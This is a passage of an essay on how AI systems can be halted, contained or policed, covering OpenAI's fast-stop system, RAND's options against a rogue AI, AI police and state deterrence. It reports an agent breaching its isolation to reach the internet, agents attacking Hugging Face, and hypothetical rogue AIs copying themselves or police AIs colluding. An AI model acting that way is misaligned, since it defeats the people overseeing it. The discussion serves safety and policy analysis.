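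Halting Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from the 15 systems that had installed it. Deleting copies of a model is hopeless once its developer has published the weights, as several Chinese companies do, because thousands of people may have downloaded them.

In other ways an AI is easier to stop than a person. Most people would think it unjust to imprison someone who had done nothing yet, but a developer can halt an agent on suspicion and restart it the next day, losing little except time.

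### Halting a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system of the same name that tracks the work OpenAI's models do on its research computers and can stop that work. OpenAI reports that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also ends if the system goes down, so an agent could not keep running just by crashing it.

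OpenAI gave more detail later that month in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers forget to write a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because machines briefly store their permission to run a model. A single order may have to stop a great deal of work, since OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to solve one famous mathematical problem.

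A fast switch helps only after someone has decided to use it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that, compared with the 35 seconds that Control Room now takes. OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for a human decision but causes some needless interruptions.

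OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. The pause could have let close rivals gain ground, and another company might have carried on. Shutting an AI down depends on someone being willing to do it, as much as punishing one does.

OpenAI relies less on isolation once its staff start using a model for everyday work. The model can then reach the internet, staff messages, source code and parts of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. A model with that much access might be able to interfere with the systems meant to stop it.

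### An AI running outside its owner's control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any time if it had known about it. Shutting down those computers would not stop a model that had copied itself to machines elsewhere. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI would try to spread quickly to any servers it could use.

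Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers the extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that an AI threatening humanity has spread around the world, or soon will, and that the United States must act quickly and alone. He sets aside any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

The most destructive option Vermeer examines is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics below. At full strength, a pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin the small components attached to it. But a windowless metal building would cut the field to a tenth, and large computing centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the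 world's land would take about 150, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover. Nobody can find out how well this would work without doing it. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but hospitals, banks, power stations and emergency services all rely on it. One way to shut it down is to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. Many of these companies are outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to stop.

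Another way is to attack the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is the more manageable plan, because only twelve organisations run the system's 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, which exist mainly for human convenience.

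Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, and Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in the time available. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to organise a search for it without the internet, then delete it.

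The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Engineers could give the vermin an off switch, but the AI might discover it and use it first. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks software of this kind is more likely to work than the pulses or the shutdown, although nobody has built it and it could itself escape control.

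He concludes that none of the three options is reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. He is pessimistic partly because he assumes that one country acts alone at short notice. Governments that had planned together would have more choices, and if they knew where an AI was running, they could cut the power there. But they might not even know who was attacking. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only after a week of game time, and tracing the attack emerged as one of their main needs.

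### AIs that police AIs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then head of AI research at Facebook, proposed something like the hunter/killer in a 2016 Facebook post, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). LeCun thought that building an AI able to take over the world would require a string of stupid engineering mistakes. If someone built one anyway, people could build a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing power, he expected the specialist to win, because the other AI would also have to spend effort on taking over the world. He labelled the post as not really serious, but in 2023 he repeated the idea on Twitter without the label. Large, well-funded groups, he wrote, could build an "AGI police" to take down an evil AI made by someone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual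 work as well as people can.)

This fits his general view of AI. He told Gizmodo that society already has checks and balances to stop evil from gaining unlimited power, and that AI will have them too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the concentration of power in a few companies' AI systems was a much bigger danger than anything else. A police force drawn from many different AIs would avoid that concentration.

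David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, also relies on rivalry. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 *Wired* essay, he compares a powerful AI to a predatory lawyer, against whom the usual defence is to hire another lawyer. He wants each AI to register an identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and people and other AIs to refuse to deal with any AI that hasn't. AIs could then compete with one another and earn rewards for exposing misconduct. Registration would give an AI something like a person's single body, which makes prison possible, but only if everyone did refuse to deal with unregistered copies.

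AI police are attractive because they might work whatever the source of the danger. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes that if defenders could stop a superintelligence in the act, they would also be protected against criminals, hostile states and companies that used one deliberately. Even openly published models would no longer threaten human survival.

Attack may be easier than defence. If police AIs stop 99% of attempts to cause a catastrophe, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is only about 5%. Defenders may do better in computer security, where one repair can protect every user of a program. A hunter/killer AI would even benefit from weak defences, since it has to break into the machines where the rogue AI is hiding.

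LeCun's condition of equal computing power may not hold either. Vermeer expects a hunter/killer to have the advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue had to find machines where it could. A rogue that had first seized the data centres, or that served a government, would have the advantage instead.

AI police may also side with the AIs they are policing. Copies of one model may all make the same decision, so an officer running on the same model as the plotters might join them. Using models from different companies would be safer, but developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may fail in the same situations. Brin's proposal to reward informers would help only if the AIs wanted the rewards more than they wanted the plot to succeed.

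Finally, people have to trust the police. Vermeer doubts that a hunter/killer can be both strong enough to win and safe enough to control, since the restrictions that keep it obedient may make it lose to an opponent that has none. I think this is the most serious objection to a force that acts on its own.

An AI police force that can only search and report needs much less trust. OpenAI already uses AIs this way. Teams of its strongest models look for gaps in the isolation of its research computers, and AI agents work with human reviewers to find users who misuse its products. An AI inspector could still withhold what it found, but its employer could plant offences to test whether it reports them, and it would have no weapons to turn on anyone.

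### Harms that leave nobody to punish

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why catching offenders afterwards may not be enough. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Banning glass would hardly have worked, and some cities would soon have been in ruins.

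Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If the threat of punishment deterred all but one person in ten million, about 800 people would remain undeterred. That would be a very good result for most crimes, but 800 people with home-made nuclear bombs could destroy most of the world's large cities.

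Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so there might be survivors to hold a trial. If nobody survives, or if an AI takeover succeeds, the chance of punishment is zero and the severity of the sentence makes no difference.

The alternative is to intercept offenders before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers. If software flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can send help or police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

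The loss of liberty would be far greater. Even if the software raised a false alarm about each person only once in a thousand years, officers would have about 22,000 false alarms to examine every day. Bostrom warns that a despotic government could use such a system to entrench its power. He presents the danger of a black ball as one reason for such surveillance, to be weighed against its dangers.

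Monitoring machines restricts liberty less than monitoring people does. OpenAI now monitors everything its most advanced models do in research and all their tool use inside the company. But after release, many of the conversations a company monitors are with members of the public, so monitoring the AI means monitoring those people too. And a developer cannot monitor a model that someone runs on their own hardware, unless governments keep track of the chips.

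### States that threaten one another's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, applies deterrence to governments instead of machines. A state that built a far superior AI might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop it before it finishes. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

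Deterrence has a much better chance against leaders than against an AI, because leaders already value their data centres, their power and their lives. But a rival has to notice the dangerous project in time. Data centres are visible from space, though an improvement in software may leave no outward sign. It is also unclear how much progress should provoke a response. And a state might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centre over a danger that its own experts dispute.

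The threat of sabotage could lead a government to hide its computers or spread them over many sites. If its AI then escaped control, the government would have more sites to shut down, and other states would know less about where the computers were.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that states instead agree to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. An agreement would specify which advances are off limits, whereas rivals relying on sabotage would have to guess. States would still need a way to detect and stop any state that cheated. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whichever way the technology develops, partly by making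 its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient. Resilience would also help if an AI escaped by accident, which a government may fail to prevent however much it fears its rivals.
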